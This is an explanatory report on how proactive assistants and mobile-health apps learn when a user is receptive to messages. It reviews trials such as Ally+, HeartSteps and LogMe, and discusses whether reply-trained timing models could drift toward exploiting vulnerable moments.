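# Learning when a user is receptive to proactive AI messages, and whether adaptive timing could come to exploit vulnerable moments

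## What it means to time a message to a person's state

A proactive message is one that an assistant or app sends when the user has not just asked for anything. The software has to choose when to send it, and a phone provides many clues about whether the time is good, such as the hour, whether the screen is unlocked, and whether the user is walking or sitting still. A model can use these clues and a record of past replies to learn when a particular person is likely to answer.

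Suppose an assistant has one message for a woman who gave up smoking last week, and it can write at 3 p.m. or at 1 a.m. At 3 p.m. she is at work, and messages that arrive then usually wait until the evening. At 1 a.m. she is awake with her phone in her hand and tends to answer within a minute, so a model that predicts replies will favour 1 a.m. That may be exactly the right time if a craving is keeping her up and the message walks her through a way to sit it out, which would have been useless at 3 p.m. But her phone activity would look the same if the message were a discount on a year's subscription that expires at 2 a.m., and it would then reach her when she is most tired and least likely to think it over.

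Assistants that write first are now mass products. In December 2026 OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* opened the company's Dots, personal assistants that "find ways to help before you ask", to subscribers on its Plus plan worldwide. One of the company's examples is a dot that notices a price drop of $300 on a TV the user bought a few weeks earlier, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a rival agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". More than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts by late October, as Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reported from a call with analysts. (Setting up an account is a low bar, so the number of people who hear from Muse unprompted on a given day could be a good deal smaller.)

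### The framework from mobile health

The best-studied methods for choosing the moment come from mobile health, which delivers health support through phones and wearables. Researchers there use a design called the just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI), which uses changing information about a person to decide whether, when and how to offer support. Nahum-Shani, Smith and colleagues set out its key components in 2018, and *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment* (Mishra, Künzler and colleagues, 2020) summarizes them as six elements. Most of these can be illustrated with MARS (mobile assistance for regulating smoking), a trial described in the University of Michigan's *Advancing mobile health interventions*.

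- The distal outcome is the ultimate goal. For the woman above, it is that she still does not smoke a year from now.
- The proximal outcome is a short-term goal on the way there, say getting through the next hour without a cigarette.
- Decision points are the times at which the system decides whether to send something. MARS has six a day, each right after a short survey.
- Tailoring variables are the facts about the person that feed the decision. The MARS survey has two questions, one on whether cigarettes are available and one on negative feelings.
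- Intervention options are everything the system could do at a decision point, including nothing. MARS has no prompt, a prompt for a low-effort way of keeping control, and a prompt for a high-effort one.
- Decision rules connect the tailoring variables to the options. A rule might run: if cigarettes are within reach and her mood is low, send the low-effort prompt, and otherwise send nothing. *Suitability of just-in-time adaptive intervention in post-COVID-19-related symptoms*, a review, has a similar example, a message on coping skills when stress is up and craving is rising.

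MARS is meant to find out what such a rule should be, so it picks an option at random at each decision point. This design is called a micro-randomized trial because it randomizes each person many times, either between sending and not sending a message or between different messages. MARS randomizes each person six times a day for ten days, or sixty times in all, and sends a follow-up survey an hour after each randomization. Investigators can then compare the hours after a prompt with the hours after no prompt to see whether prompting helps, under what conditions it helps most, and whether the effect fades over the ten days. The results apply only to the proximal outcome the investigators chose beforehand. A micro-randomized trial whose proximal outcome was whether people replied would find the best times for getting replies, regardless of the effect on their smoking.

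The six definitions describe the distal outcome as the goal the intervention is meant to achieve, but they do not say who sets that goal. In a smoking trial this hardly comes up, since the participant and the investigator both want her to stop. But a company selling subscriptions could also fill in all six slots, with revenue over the year as the distal outcome, a purchase within the hour as the proximal one, the same phone signals as tailoring variables, and a rule for choosing among offers. This design would work just as well, but it would lack the other half of the framework, which concerns the conditions under which a designer should send anything at all.

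### When to send and when to stay silent

Those conditions depend on three states. A state of vulnerability is a period of higher risk of a bad health outcome, such as a craving in the first week without cigarettes. A state of opportunity is a period when the person is especially open to a change for the better; *Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions to Promote Behavioral Health* gives the example of an adult with social anxiety in a public place, where a prompt to approach someone could help. A state of receptivity is a period when the person can receive, process and use the support on offer. Vulnerability or opportunity gives the designer a reason to send a message, which has some chance of working if the person is also receptive.

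In the University of Michigan group's account, a JITAI intervenes only when a state of vulnerability or opportunity occurs and the person is receptive, and it avoids intervening where support is unnecessary or could harm. A decision point can therefore rightly end without a message. If our ex-smoker has no urge to smoke at 3 p.m., the system should send her nothing then, no matter how quickly she would have answered. The framework doesn't rule out messages at night. Susan Murphy, who worked on the framework with Nahum-Shani, describes the idea in the University of Michigan's *Murphy on extending health support via a smart phone and JITAI* as extending support into a person's real life, "at 2 a.m. in a stairwell, for example".

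Some designers ask for more. *Advancing Understanding of Just-in-Time States for Supporting Physical Activity (Project JustWalk JITAI)*, the protocol of a walking study, requires need, receptivity and also an "opportunity to act", by which it means that the person could go for a walk now if they wanted to. (That is a different use of "opportunity" from the one above, and the two get mixed up easily.)

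Existing systems often account for vulnerability or receptivity, but not both. *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms*, a micro-randomized trial, notes that mental-health JITAIs rarely consider receptivity. The researchers suspect that their fixed cutoff for distress may have caught moments when participants were distressed but did not see an occasion to seek support. They leave open whether a decision rule should use vulnerability alone, and suggest that the answer may depend on what the app offers: a prompt to contact a friend may suit a receptive moment, while a breathing exercise may do more during acute distress.

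The models in Ally+, the step-count coach that Mishra and colleagues built, looked for moments when people were receptive, meaning likely to reply, but did not check whether they needed encouragement then. If no such moment came within half an hour, the app sent the message anyway. This is sensible for an experiment on timing, since every planned message yields data, but it means that the best-known test of learned timing tested receptivity without considering need or allowing the app to stay silent. A commercial assistant could also copy this approach more easily than one based on need, because it can log replies automatically, whereas finding out whether somebody needs help takes a survey, a sensor or a theory.

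### Two meanings of "vulnerable"

In the JITAI literature, Mishra and colleagues define vulnerability as "a period of heightened susceptibility for a negative health outcome", meaning a relapse or a bout of stress. A person can be vulnerable in this sense without anyone doing anything to them. In everyday speech, a vulnerable person is often someone whom others could take advantage of. This is closer to the sense that matters for exploitation, which concerns moments when someone else can more easily sway a person against their own interests.

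A person can be at risk of a health lapse and susceptible to a sales pitch at the same time, as a tired woman craving a cigarette at 1 a.m. may well be. But either state can occur without the other. Walking past her old smoking corner at noon, the same woman could be at high risk of smoking yet quite able to turn down a sales pitch. A man with no health worries, in high spirits after a pay rise, could be easily persuaded to buy an upgrade he will regret. How often the two states coincide is an empirical question, and a good part of the dispute over learned timing depends on the answer.

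Confusing these meanings can make every JITAI look predatory, because it seeks people out at vulnerable moments by design, or make any system that detects vulnerability look caring, because health apps do the same. Gambling shows why both inferences fail. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* applies the three states to people with gambling problems, for whom a strong urge to bet would be a state of vulnerability. An app could use a detector for that urge to time a coping exercise, but a bookmaker could use the same detector to time a free bet, and greater accuracy would help both.

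### Looking, staying and using

Receptivity is broader than two older, related concepts from research on phone notifications, interruptibility and engagement. Interruptibility is whether an incoming notification can get a person to open or view it. Engagement is whether the content attracts and then holds their attention.

Two deployments that Mishra and colleagues describe show the difference. Okoshi and colleagues' result concerns interruptibility. When they held notifications back until a break between activities, response times fell by up to 49% in a study with over 680,000 users. Pielot and colleagues used a model to guess when people were bored and offered them entertaining content at those times, and people were more likely to engage with it. Both results could hold even if nobody needed the content. Boredom predicts engagement well, but it has no obvious connection with whether the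 time was well spent.

Mishra and colleagues, following their earlier work, loosely define receptivity as a combination of interruptibility, engagement, and the person's subjective perception of the support. A driver waiting at a red light may glance at the phone and even tap on it, but cannot act on a suggestion to get up and stretch. Choi, Park and colleagues, in *Multi-stage receptivity model for mobile just-in-time health intervention*, therefore extend the older models of interruptibility to a process with several stages of conscious and subconscious decisions. *Graphing the Everyday* (2026) also distinguishes receptivity from contextual availability, because raw sensor signals correlate only loosely with whether a person is psychologically available. A phone that lies still may belong to someone who is resting or someone who is arguing.

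Researchers define receptivity as covering receiving, processing and using support, but they measure something much narrower. The protocol of the original Ally trial, *Investigating Intervention Components and Exploring States of Receptivity for a Smartphone App*, treats receptivity as whether people respond to a notification and how fast. The models in Ally+ train on the just-in-time response, a reply within ten minutes of the message. That reply is to a greeting such as "Good morning", and the coach sends the actual support only after the person has answered. Mishra and colleagues also count how often people reply more than once in the ten minutes, which is a little closer to measuring engagement, but the models are not trained on that count.

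### Reply, compliance and endorsement

A reply is any answer to the message. Compliance is doing what the message asks. Endorsement is the user's later, calm judgement that the message was welcome and useful.

*Toward a Smartphone-Based and Conversational Agent–Delivered ... Lifestyle Intervention*, a two-week study with older adults affected by cognitive decline, separates replies from compliance. The chatbot first checks whether there is room for a suggestion, then asks whether the person feels able and willing to do the activity later that day. Only if both answers are positive does it suggest something, such as a 30-minute walk. In the evening it asks whether they did it. The exchange up to the suggestion shows whether people reply, and the evening question measures self-reported compliance. Measuring endorsement would take one more question, preferably on another day, about whether the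 person was glad the chatbot asked.

Reply, compliance and endorsement can diverge, which affects what a model learns. In an assistant that accepts free text, "leave me alone" typed within a minute is a just-in-time response and counts as a success. The ex-smoker might read the coping message at 1 a.m., do the exercise, feel better and never answer, which a model trained on replies would record as a failure. Or she might answer at once, buy the subscription, and wish the next morning that she had never seen the message. A measure that combined replies and compliance would still count this as a success. *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions* (2025) defines receptivity as willingness and ability to engage with an intervention and act on it. This is closer to a health app's purpose, but acting on a message is good for the user only if the suggested action is good for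 them.

Endorsement is also an imperfect measure, because people forget, they talk themselves into liking what they bought, and some resent a nudge that helped them. But it is the only one of the three measures in which the user judges the message instead of reacting to it.

Researchers have tested two kinds of timing model on whether users reply. A static model is the same for everyone and never changes, while an adaptive model retrains on each user's responses. With either model, people may reply at moments when they receive messages they later endorse, but those moments may also include times when people comply with things they would otherwise refuse. This concern is more pressing for the adaptive model, which could shift towards such times for each user without anyone deciding that it should.

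## How static and adaptive models learn when people will reply

Both kinds of model learn from records of earlier messages. Each record contains the phone's sensor readings when a message arrived and whether the person answered. The records behind the best-known pair of models came from Ally, a chatbot that encouraged people in Switzerland to walk more. In *Exploring the State-of-Receptivity for mHealth Interventions*, Künzler, Mishra and colleagues (2019) followed 189 Ally users for six weeks, 141 on iPhones and 48 on Android phones.

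Ally greeted each person two or three times a day: between 8 and 10 a.m. to set a step goal, at 8 p.m. to report whether they had reached it, and on about half the days at a random time in between to check progress. People answered most greetings in the end, 72% of them on iPhones and 81% on Android. Just-in-time responses, the replies within ten minutes, were much rarer, at 21% and 25%. (The ten-minute limit goes back to research by Mehrotra and colleagues, who found that people view over 60% of their notifications within ten minutes and leave the rest for a long time.)

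### Signals that went with quick replies

The table lists the signals that the later Ally+ models used, with the pattern among iPhone users in this first study.

| Signal | Values | Replies within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Type of day | weekday or weekend | more on weekdays |
| Time of day | morning, afternoon or evening | most between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., fewest after 6 p.m. |
| Battery status | charging, discharging or full | fewer when full |
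| Battery level | 1% to 100% | no clear link on its own |
| Lock state | locked or unlocked | more when unlocked |
| Time since the lock state changed | seconds | fewer as time passes |
| Wi-Fi | connected or not | more when connected |
| Physical activity | still, on foot, running, on a bike or in a vehicle | more on foot than when still or in a vehicle |

Most of these signals are probably proxies for something else. A full battery suggests the phone has been charging for a while, out of reach, and Wi-Fi suggests the person is indoors or somewhere familiar. iPhone users also replied more when they had locked and unlocked the phone several times in the past few minutes. Künzler and colleagues suggest they could have been fiddling with it out of boredom.

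None of the signals measures mood. The JITAI framework treats mood as part of receptivity, but Künzler and colleagues limited their study to context and did not evaluate people's psychological, physiological or social state. They did give a personality survey at the start. Older people and people with higher neuroticism scores replied within ten minutes more often, though the link with neuroticism was only just significant (p = 0.049, where the usual cut-off is 0.05). The p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real link.

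People were up to 30% more likely to meet their step goal on days when they answered more greetings quickly, and they replied more the day after meeting it. Künzler and colleagues speculate that replying and walking reinforce each other, but stress that their data cannot show cause and effect. People also reply more while on foot, as the table shows, which could explain part of this link. Days with more walking would then bring more quick replies, regardless of whether the chatbot affected how much people walked.

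### What a 77% gain in F1 amounts to

The most quoted result of the first study is a 77% gain in F1 over a biased random classifier. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the moments the model flagged as receptive at which the person did reply in time. Recall is the share of all the moments with timely replies that the model managed to flag. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

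F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The biased random classifier guesses "receptive" at random, as often as timely replies occurred in the training data. That rate was about 21% on iPhones, so the classifier's precision, recall and F1 are all about 0.21. Compared with this baseline, a model using only the contextual signals had an F1 of 0.31, roughly 50% better, and adding age, gender and personality raised it to 0.36, or 71% better.

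The 77% gain comes from the Android model, which used data from only 48 users and included age, gender and personality as well as context. With context alone, the Android gain was 51%. Age, gender and personality don't change during the day, so on their own they can help a model predict who replies, but not when. The gain of about 50% is therefore more relevant to choosing when to message a particular person.

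Even that gain is measured against a low baseline. A classifier that flagged every moment would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.21, which gives an F1 of 0.35 without using any information about the users. A good F1 therefore does not show that a model is useful for timing. Precision is more informative here. On iPhones, it rose to 0.38 in the model with traits, so nearly four in ten flagged moments brought a quick reply, compared with two in ten moments overall. Only a live test could show whether a model could achieve something similar while choosing the moments, rather than just labelling past ones.

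### How Ally+ picked a moment

Mishra and colleagues ran that test in the autumn of 2019 with 83 people, each enrolled for three weeks. They recruited through Facebook advertisements, and 64 of the 83 were women. Ally+ followed these steps for each greeting.

1. The server picked a random time within one of three daily blocks and sent the app a silent signal.
2. The app drew a delivery model at random. In a person's first seven days it drew either the control model or the static model, with equal odds. From the eighth day the adaptive model joined the draw, again with equal odds.
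3. If the draw gave the control model, the app sent the greeting at once. If it gave one of the other two, the app read the phone's signals and sent the greeting only if the model predicted a reply within ten minutes.
4. If the model predicted no such reply, the app ran the same model again every five minutes for up to 30 minutes.
5. If the model had still not found a receptive moment by then, the app sent the greeting in the 31st minute and recorded it as a control message.

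The app drew a model at random for each greeting, so most people received greetings from more than one model, and their responses to each could be compared. A model could delay a greeting by at most half an hour. It might wait for someone to pick up the phone after lunch, but it could not choose between the afternoon and the middle of the night.

The models predicted only whether people would reply to the greeting, which was something like "Hello [name]", and the advice that followed did not depend on which model had timed it. Because people answered before they saw any content, Mishra and colleagues think the models might also work for other chat-based coaches. They are less confident about messages that ask people to do more than reply, such as taking ten deep breaths or taking medication. The paper reports no comparison of step counts between the three models, so it does not show whether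 better timing led to more walking.

### The static and the adaptive model

The static model was a support vector machine. Each past greeting is a point in a space with one axis for each signal, labelled by whether the person replied in time. The model finds the boundary that separates the two kinds of point with the widest margin, then classifies a new moment by the side it falls on. Mishra and colleagues trained the model on the 141 iPhone users of the first study and tested it on groups of users left out of the training. It scored an F1 of 0.36, against 0.25 for a random baseline. They tuned it for recall, so that it would catch most of the good moments even if that meant more false alarms.

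The adaptive model used logistic regression, which gives each signal a weight, adds up the weighted signals and converts the sum into a probability. It combined a population model, P1, which learned from the first study, with a personal model, P2, which learned only from the person's own replies. Each time the draw selected the adaptive model, the app retrained it on any new data, averaged the outputs of P1 and P2, and sent the greeting if the average was above 0.50.

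The researchers kept the two apart because P1 had 600 data points, while each participant would receive only 40 to 50 greetings in the whole study. The personal data would have made little difference in a single pool, but averaging the two models' outputs gives it a great deal of influence. In Mishra and colleagues' example, the models output 0.20 and 0.90. The average is 0.55, so the app sends the greeting.

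If the 0.90 comes from the personal model, the population data indicate a poor moment, but the app still goes ahead because of a personal record that holds at most 21 greetings at the end of the first week. If the population model (P1) had 70% of the weight and the personal model (P2) had 30%, the result would be 0.41 and the app would wait. The researchers considered giving the personal model a low weight at first and raising it as data came in, but they had no earlier work to guide them, so they used equal weights.

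The two probabilities may also be on different scales. To make P1 light enough to run on a phone, the researchers trimmed its training data to about equal numbers of receptive and non-receptive moments. Quick replies were much rarer in real life, and a model trained on balanced data tends to overestimate how likely they are. The paper describes this step only for P1.

The static and adaptive models differed in more than whether they kept learning. The static model was a support vector machine trained on the full records, while the adaptive model was a pair of logistic regressions, one of them trained on a reduced dataset. A gap between their results therefore can't be attributed to the updating alone. Mishra and colleagues say that comparing the two models was not their reason for deploying them.

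### What counted as a receptive moment

The personal model could only be as good as its labels, and the app assigned those by three rules.

- If the person replied within ten minutes, the app labelled the moment of sending as receptive.
- If the person replied later, it labelled the moment of sending as non-receptive and the moment of the reply as receptive.
- If the person never replied, it labelled the moment of sending as non-receptive.

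At the control model's reply rates, 100 greetings would get about 28 quick replies and 37 late ones, so the second rule would supply more than half of the receptive labels. The person chose when to send each late reply, and no greeting had been tried at that moment. The phone must also have been unlocked and in use, since the person was typing or tapping an answer. The personal model therefore learns, in large part, to recognise a phone in use.

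If the woman from the smoking example received a greeting at 3 p.m. and answered it at 1 a.m., this rule would label 3 p.m. as a bad moment and 1 a.m. as a good one. Ally+ could not have acted on the second label because it sent its last greeting of the day at around 9 p.m., but an assistant that can write at any hour could act on it.

Under the third rule, silence is treated as evidence that the moment was a bad one. But people also stop replying because they have lost interest in the app. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that, in such systems generally, missing responses can reflect disengagement and are not a neutral outcome. If someone had given up on Ally+, their silence would have trained the personal model to classify every moment as a bad one.

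### What the trial found

The analysis covered 2,023 greetings: 1,091 under the control model, 691 under the static model and 241 under the adaptive model. The table shows the control model's results and the difference each of the other two models made.

| Measure | Control | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply within ten minutes | 28.4% | +10.8 points (p < 0.001) | +4.4 points (p = 0.27) |
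| Reply at any time | 65.6% | +8.0 points (p = 0.003) | +7.7 points (p = 0.048) |
| More than one reply within ten minutes | 26.8% | +9.3 points (p < 0.001) | +3.0 points (p = 0.44) |
| Average delay before replying | 90.5 minutes | 16.7 minutes shorter (p = 0.14) | 4.0 minutes shorter (p = 0.82) |

The static model clearly did better than random timing on quick replies. Users replied within ten minutes to about 39 of every 100 greetings it timed, compared with 28 of every 100 sent at random times, a relative gain of 38%. The "up to 40%" in the paper's abstract is also a relative gain. For the adaptive model, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.4 percentage points worse than control to 12.2 points better, so it is unclear from the trial whether the model helped.

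These figures pool messages from everyone. A second analysis compared each person with themselves, using only the 61 people who received at least one adaptive message. The static model's lead in quick replies remained, at 10.1 points (p = 0.002), but the adaptive model's lead shrank to 2.7 points (p = 0.56).

The adaptive model's one significant average result, a 7.7-point lead in replies at any time, fell to 3.1 points in the same analysis and was no longer significant (p = 0.49). This is probably because these 61 people were more responsive to begin with. They eventually answered 73.8% of their control greetings, compared with 65.6% for the whole group.

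The case for the adaptive model rests on how its results changed over time. *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions* (Mishra, Künzler and colleagues, 2023), a shorter account of the same trial, reports that the rate of quick replies fell by 0.69 points a day under the control model (p = 0.011) and was roughly flat under the static model. Under the adaptive model it rose by 0.92 points a day, though not significantly (p = 0.287). Conversation engagement, meaning more than one reply within ten minutes, rose significantly under the adaptive model, by 1.56 points a day (p = 0.045).

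By day 19 the fitted line for quick replies under the adaptive model had passed the static model's. Mishra and colleagues expect that it would have kept rising for a while before levelling off. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. Replying twice within ten minutes requires a first reply, and in this trial more than nine in ten people who replied quickly replied again. The two measures therefore capture nearly the same behaviour, so it is odd that only one shows a significant trend. With 241 messages spread over two weeks, chance could easily account for the difference.

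### Problems with the trial

The adaptive model had so few messages because of a software bug. Two or three weeks into data collection, the researchers noticed that the app never selected it. They fixed the bug and asked everyone to update, but some participants had already finished and others did not install the update. The 61 people who got adaptive messages received an average of about four. Having to install the update may also explain why they were more responsive than the other participants.

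The static model's result has a second problem. When a model had identified no receptive moment for 30 minutes, the app sent the greeting anyway and counted it as a control message. If people were less likely to answer at those moments, this lowered the control response rate and made the models look better. Mishra and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that the control model sends at random times, that 31 minutes after a random time is still random, and that the models only pick out receptive moments from a series of random ones.

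The defence accounts for clock time but not for the person's state. A phone that has been charging in another room for half an hour is probably still there a minute later. The result being defended depends on the models having at least some skill, and if they do, a stretch they reject seven times in a row should be worse than average for getting a reply.

Judging by the message counts, at least 200 or so of the 1,091 control messages, nearly a fifth, were probably ones that a model had rejected. The app should have drawn the control and static models about equally often. At least 241 draws went to the adaptive model, which leaves at most 1,782 for the other two, or about 891 each. The records show 691 static messages and about 200 more control messages than the 891 expected.

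Suppose all 200 came from the static model, and people answered 20% of them within ten minutes (an invented figure, since the paper doesn't give the real one). The true control rate would then be 30.3%. If the 200 are also counted under the model the app had assigned them, the static model's rate drops to 34.9%, and its lead falls from 10.8 points to 4.6. If people replied at the rejected moments as often as at any others, as the researchers' defence implies, the lead would still fall to 8.4 points, because the static model's rate would now include its failures. So the static model probably did find better moments, but using it would have raised the overall reply rate by less than the headline figure.

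The researchers also told participants that the trial was about how different contexts affect physical activity, and revealed its real aim by email at the end of the three weeks. Ethics boards had approved this. It kept people from changing how they answered, which is a reasonable choice for measuring natural behaviour, but the results therefore describe people who did not know the app was learning when they were likely to reply.

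### A trial that found no gain

An earlier trial had less encouraging results. Morrison, Hargood and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Timing and Frequency of Push Notifications on Usage*, tested learned timing in Healthy Mind, a stress-management app they offered to employees in the UK. They analysed 77 people in three groups. One group of 25 received up to three notifications a day, sent when a personal model predicted a response. Of the other two groups, one received a notification every day and the other received one every three days, by default at a random time between 5 and 8 p.m.

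Each personal model was a naive Bayes classifier, which treated location, movement and time as separate evidence and combined them into a probability. The groups viewed nearly the same share of their notifications: 29.8% with learned timing, 28.1% with daily notifications and 30.5% with occasional ones. People with learned timing did what the notification suggested slightly more often, 25% of the time against 19% in both other groups. But they also took longer on average to view notifications, and more of them stopped using the app within two weeks (60%, against 42% and 39%). The groups were too small for any of these differences to be strong evidence, and Morrison and colleagues say that the trial lacked the statistical power to test them.

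Mishra and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of a gain. The location labels that Healthy Mind used had shown no significant link with replies among Ally's iPhone users, and a personal model that stops learning after an initial period may never have had enough data. The second point is plausible, since the app needed only about two notifications before its model took over. (The two papers don't quite agree on the facts here, because Morrison and colleagues describe timing that the app refined after every notification.)

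A third possibility is that the comparison was harder. Morrison and colleagues chose 5 to 8 p.m. because earlier research suggested that people engage with such apps outside working hours, and users could change the window. The learned model was therefore compared with a sensible guess that users could correct, while the models in Ally+ were compared with random moments within a block of the day. A company or clinic deciding whether to adopt learned timing would want to know whether it works better than a sensible guess that users can correct, but the only evidence here on that question is a small trial with no clear result.

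Interviews with six of the participants also show that responses can reveal little about whether the app is helping. One woman's falling response rate was a sign that the app had worked. She said that she had followed the prompts at first, then learned the techniques and used them when she needed them, mostly without the app.

### Newer models

Few researchers have used receptivity models live since then, at least in mental health. *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health*, a systematic review, found only one JITAI that accounted for receptivity, through a daily questionnaire on when users expected to be receptive.

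*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest recent deployment of an adaptive model, in a trial of LowSalt4Life 2, an app-based programme on salt intake for people with high blood pressure. One arm of the trial used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. The researchers designed the algorithm to send a reminder when the person was likely to open the app in the next 30 minutes, and to hold back when earlier data suggested that a reminder would be less effective. Ally+, by contrast, always sent its greeting eventually. The LowSalt4Life 2 algorithm still targets a response to the app, though, rather than a change in how much salt people eat.

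*Machine Learning-based Context-Aware EMAs* (2025) adds data from wearables and reports a higher F1 than the 0.31 from the first Ally study. But F1 depends heavily on how often people reply, as the always-yes classifier showed, so a higher score on a different group of people may not mean a better model. The study was also offline, so nobody received a message at a time the model had chosen.

A more basic change is to use people's own reports as the label instead of their replies. In *PULSE* (2026), a system for cancer survivors, an agent built on a large language model examines phone-sensor data and optional diary entries. The labels are people's reports of whether they want support and whether they are available. *PULSE* analyses these separately, whereas a reply combines them, since someone may want help but be in a meeting, or be free all evening but not want help.

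*Graphing the Everyday* has users describe their routines, so that the system starts from their own account of when they expect to be reachable. It notes that models can predict receptivity only "to a degree". But Morrison and colleagues cite evidence that people are also poor at predicting when they will be available, and that text messages sent at times users had marked as good were hardly more welcome than messages at other times.

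### Learning what to suggest instead of when

Some systems that adapt to the user do not learn timing. In *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions*, 70 students in India used an app called LogMe for two weeks. The researchers set the app to prompt them at 55 minutes past every hour from morning until evening, because classes usually end then. The students reported what they were doing and whether they were with other people. The app suggested a short task, such as neck rolls or listening to music, and then asked whether they would do it at that moment. "Yes" counted as a reward of 1, "Yes, but not feasible right now" as 0.5, and "No" as 0.

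The app chose the task by Thompson sampling, which balances options that have done well against options that have hardly been tried. For each task, the algorithm keeps a range of plausible success rates that narrows as data accumulate. With yes-or-no rewards, this range is usually a beta distribution, whose two parameters track successes and failures. At each prompt, the algorithm draws a random value from every task's range, suggests the task with the highest value, and uses the reward to update that task's range.

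Suppose students have accepted music 80 times out of 100 and neck rolls one time out of two. The draws for music will all be close to 0.8. The draws for neck rolls will vary widely, so now and then one will be higher than the draw for music, and the model will suggest neck rolls again. If students keep refusing them, the draws for neck rolls will settle around a low value and the model will rarely suggest them.

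LogMe ran a separate version of this algorithm for each of ten activities, such as studying, eating and walking. The starting values came from a survey of 19 other students, and the researchers dropped any task that fewer than 40% of those students thought feasible during the activity, so the app never suggested writing a journal on a walk. Since the prompt times were fixed, the algorithm learned which task to suggest in each situation, but not when to suggest it.

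The average reward was above 0.5 for every activity, which the researchers treat as above baseline. But 0.5 is not the score of another method, and the study describes no comparison group of students who received random suggestions. Thompson sampling did beat random choice in simulations that used randomly generated answers. The reward also measures only what students said they were willing to do. The researchers told them they did not have to carry out the task, and did not track whether they did.

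In the study's location data, students near the campus sports facilities answered the fewest prompts and took the longest to answer, probably because they had put their phones aside. Those who did answer there reported the highest willingness to do the suggested task, but they may have been keener than the students who didn't answer, whose willingness wasn't recorded. A model trained on quick replies would therefore learn to avoid sending prompts there, while one trained on willingness would learn to favour the location.

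## The case that learned timing helps users

Most health apps do nothing until someone opens them. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* calls these "pull" interventions, because people have to fetch the support themselves. In "push" interventions, the software decides when to offer it. Designers of just-in-time adaptive interventions (JITAIs) favour push because the people who most need help often find it hard to ask. A woman who is trying to quit smoking and is about to light a cigarette may not remember, or may not want to remember, that her phone has an exercise for this. There is also little time to help her. *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation* (Vinci, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) notes that most lapses come within a week of quitting.

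A push message can distract a driver, so MARS withholds prompts from anyone who seems to be driving. More often, people ignore badly timed prompts, and after enough of them they mute or delete the app and lose the useful prompts too. The designers therefore want to send few messages and time them well. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* (Zhang, Dziak and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as the right amount of support at the right time and place, "but no more".

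Someone still has to work out which moments those are. A psychologist could write a rule, but Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) argue in *Personalized HeartSteps* that behavioural theories are often too immature to specify which message to send and when. A rule that suits one group may also fail with another. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) compare successive trials of HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks, in *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*. Participants in Seattle walked most between noon and 3 p.m., while those in a later trial in Southern California had peaks in the early morning and late afternoon. Both points support learning from each user, but neither requires the model to learn from replies.

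### What walking suggestions achieved

HeartSteps is the fullest example of a system that learns timing from a health outcome. Its first trial involved no learning, because the team first wanted to know whether the suggestions worked at all. *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (Yu and Qian, 2024) describes the design. For 42 days, 37 sedentary adults each had five decision points a day, at times they had chosen. At each one, the app suggested a walk of two to five minutes with probability 0.3, suggested getting up to move for a minute or two with probability 0.3, and otherwise sent nothing. A wristband counted steps. The table shows how many steps a message added in the next 30 minutes, from a baseline of about 253 when the app sent nothing.

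| Message | Average over six weeks | At the start of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Either suggestion | +35 steps, or 14% (p = 0.06) | +167 steps, or 66% (p < 0.01) |
| Walking suggestion | +59 steps, or 24% (p = 0.02) | +271 steps, or 107% (p < 0.01) |
| Suggestion to get up and move | no detectable effect | |

Because the app chose at random, these differences can be attributed to the messages. The Ally studies did not allow that conclusion about step counts. But the effects are small. An average of 59 steps is about half a minute of walking, which could mean that roughly one suggestion in five led to a walk of just under three minutes and the rest were ignored. Since the effect started at 271 steps and averaged only 59, it must have been slight for most of the six weeks.

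Liao and colleagues found in the same data that suggestions had less effect when the person had recently received many. That points to fatigue, but novelty could produce much the same pattern, because everyone starts with no recent messages and the count builds up as the app becomes familiar.

Yu and Qian went back to the minute-by-minute step counts and found that people began to respond about 10 minutes after a message and stopped at around 40, so a 30-minute window misses the end of the response. They also found that people were generally more responsive on weekdays and when they had recently been sitting. The weekday result matches the Ally data. The other one doesn't: Ally's iPhone users replied less when they were still than when they were on foot. A model trained on replies would therefore tend to favour people who are already up and about, while a walking suggestion seems to do more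 for those who have been sitting. (These were different apps with different users, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

### An algorithm that pays for tiring the user

Liao and colleagues designed the second version of HeartSteps for people with stage 1 hypertension, or mildly raised blood pressure. The system automatically determines whether to send a walking suggestion.

1. At each of five times a day, which the user picks, the app checks whether a message is appropriate. If the person may be driving, it sends nothing.
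2. The algorithm estimates how much a suggestion would add to the reward, which is the logarithm of the steps taken in the next 30 minutes. The estimate depends on the person's location, how variable their steps at this time of day have been over the past week, how much they use the app, and how many suggestions they have had lately.
3. It estimates how much the message would cost in later walking.
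4. It sends the suggestion with a probability equal to its confidence that the gain exceeds the cost, but never below 10% or above 80%.
5. Each night, it updates its estimates with the day's step counts.

The logarithm gives an increase from 100 steps to 200 the same reward as one from 1,000 to 2,000, so the algorithm can get a large reward for getting an inactive person to move a little. The fourth step is a form of Thompson sampling, which LogMe used to choose tasks.

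The cost in the third step depends on a running count of recent suggestions, which Liao and colleagues call the dosage. Between one decision point and the next, the algorithm updates it by this rule:

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the last decision point (otherwise + 0)

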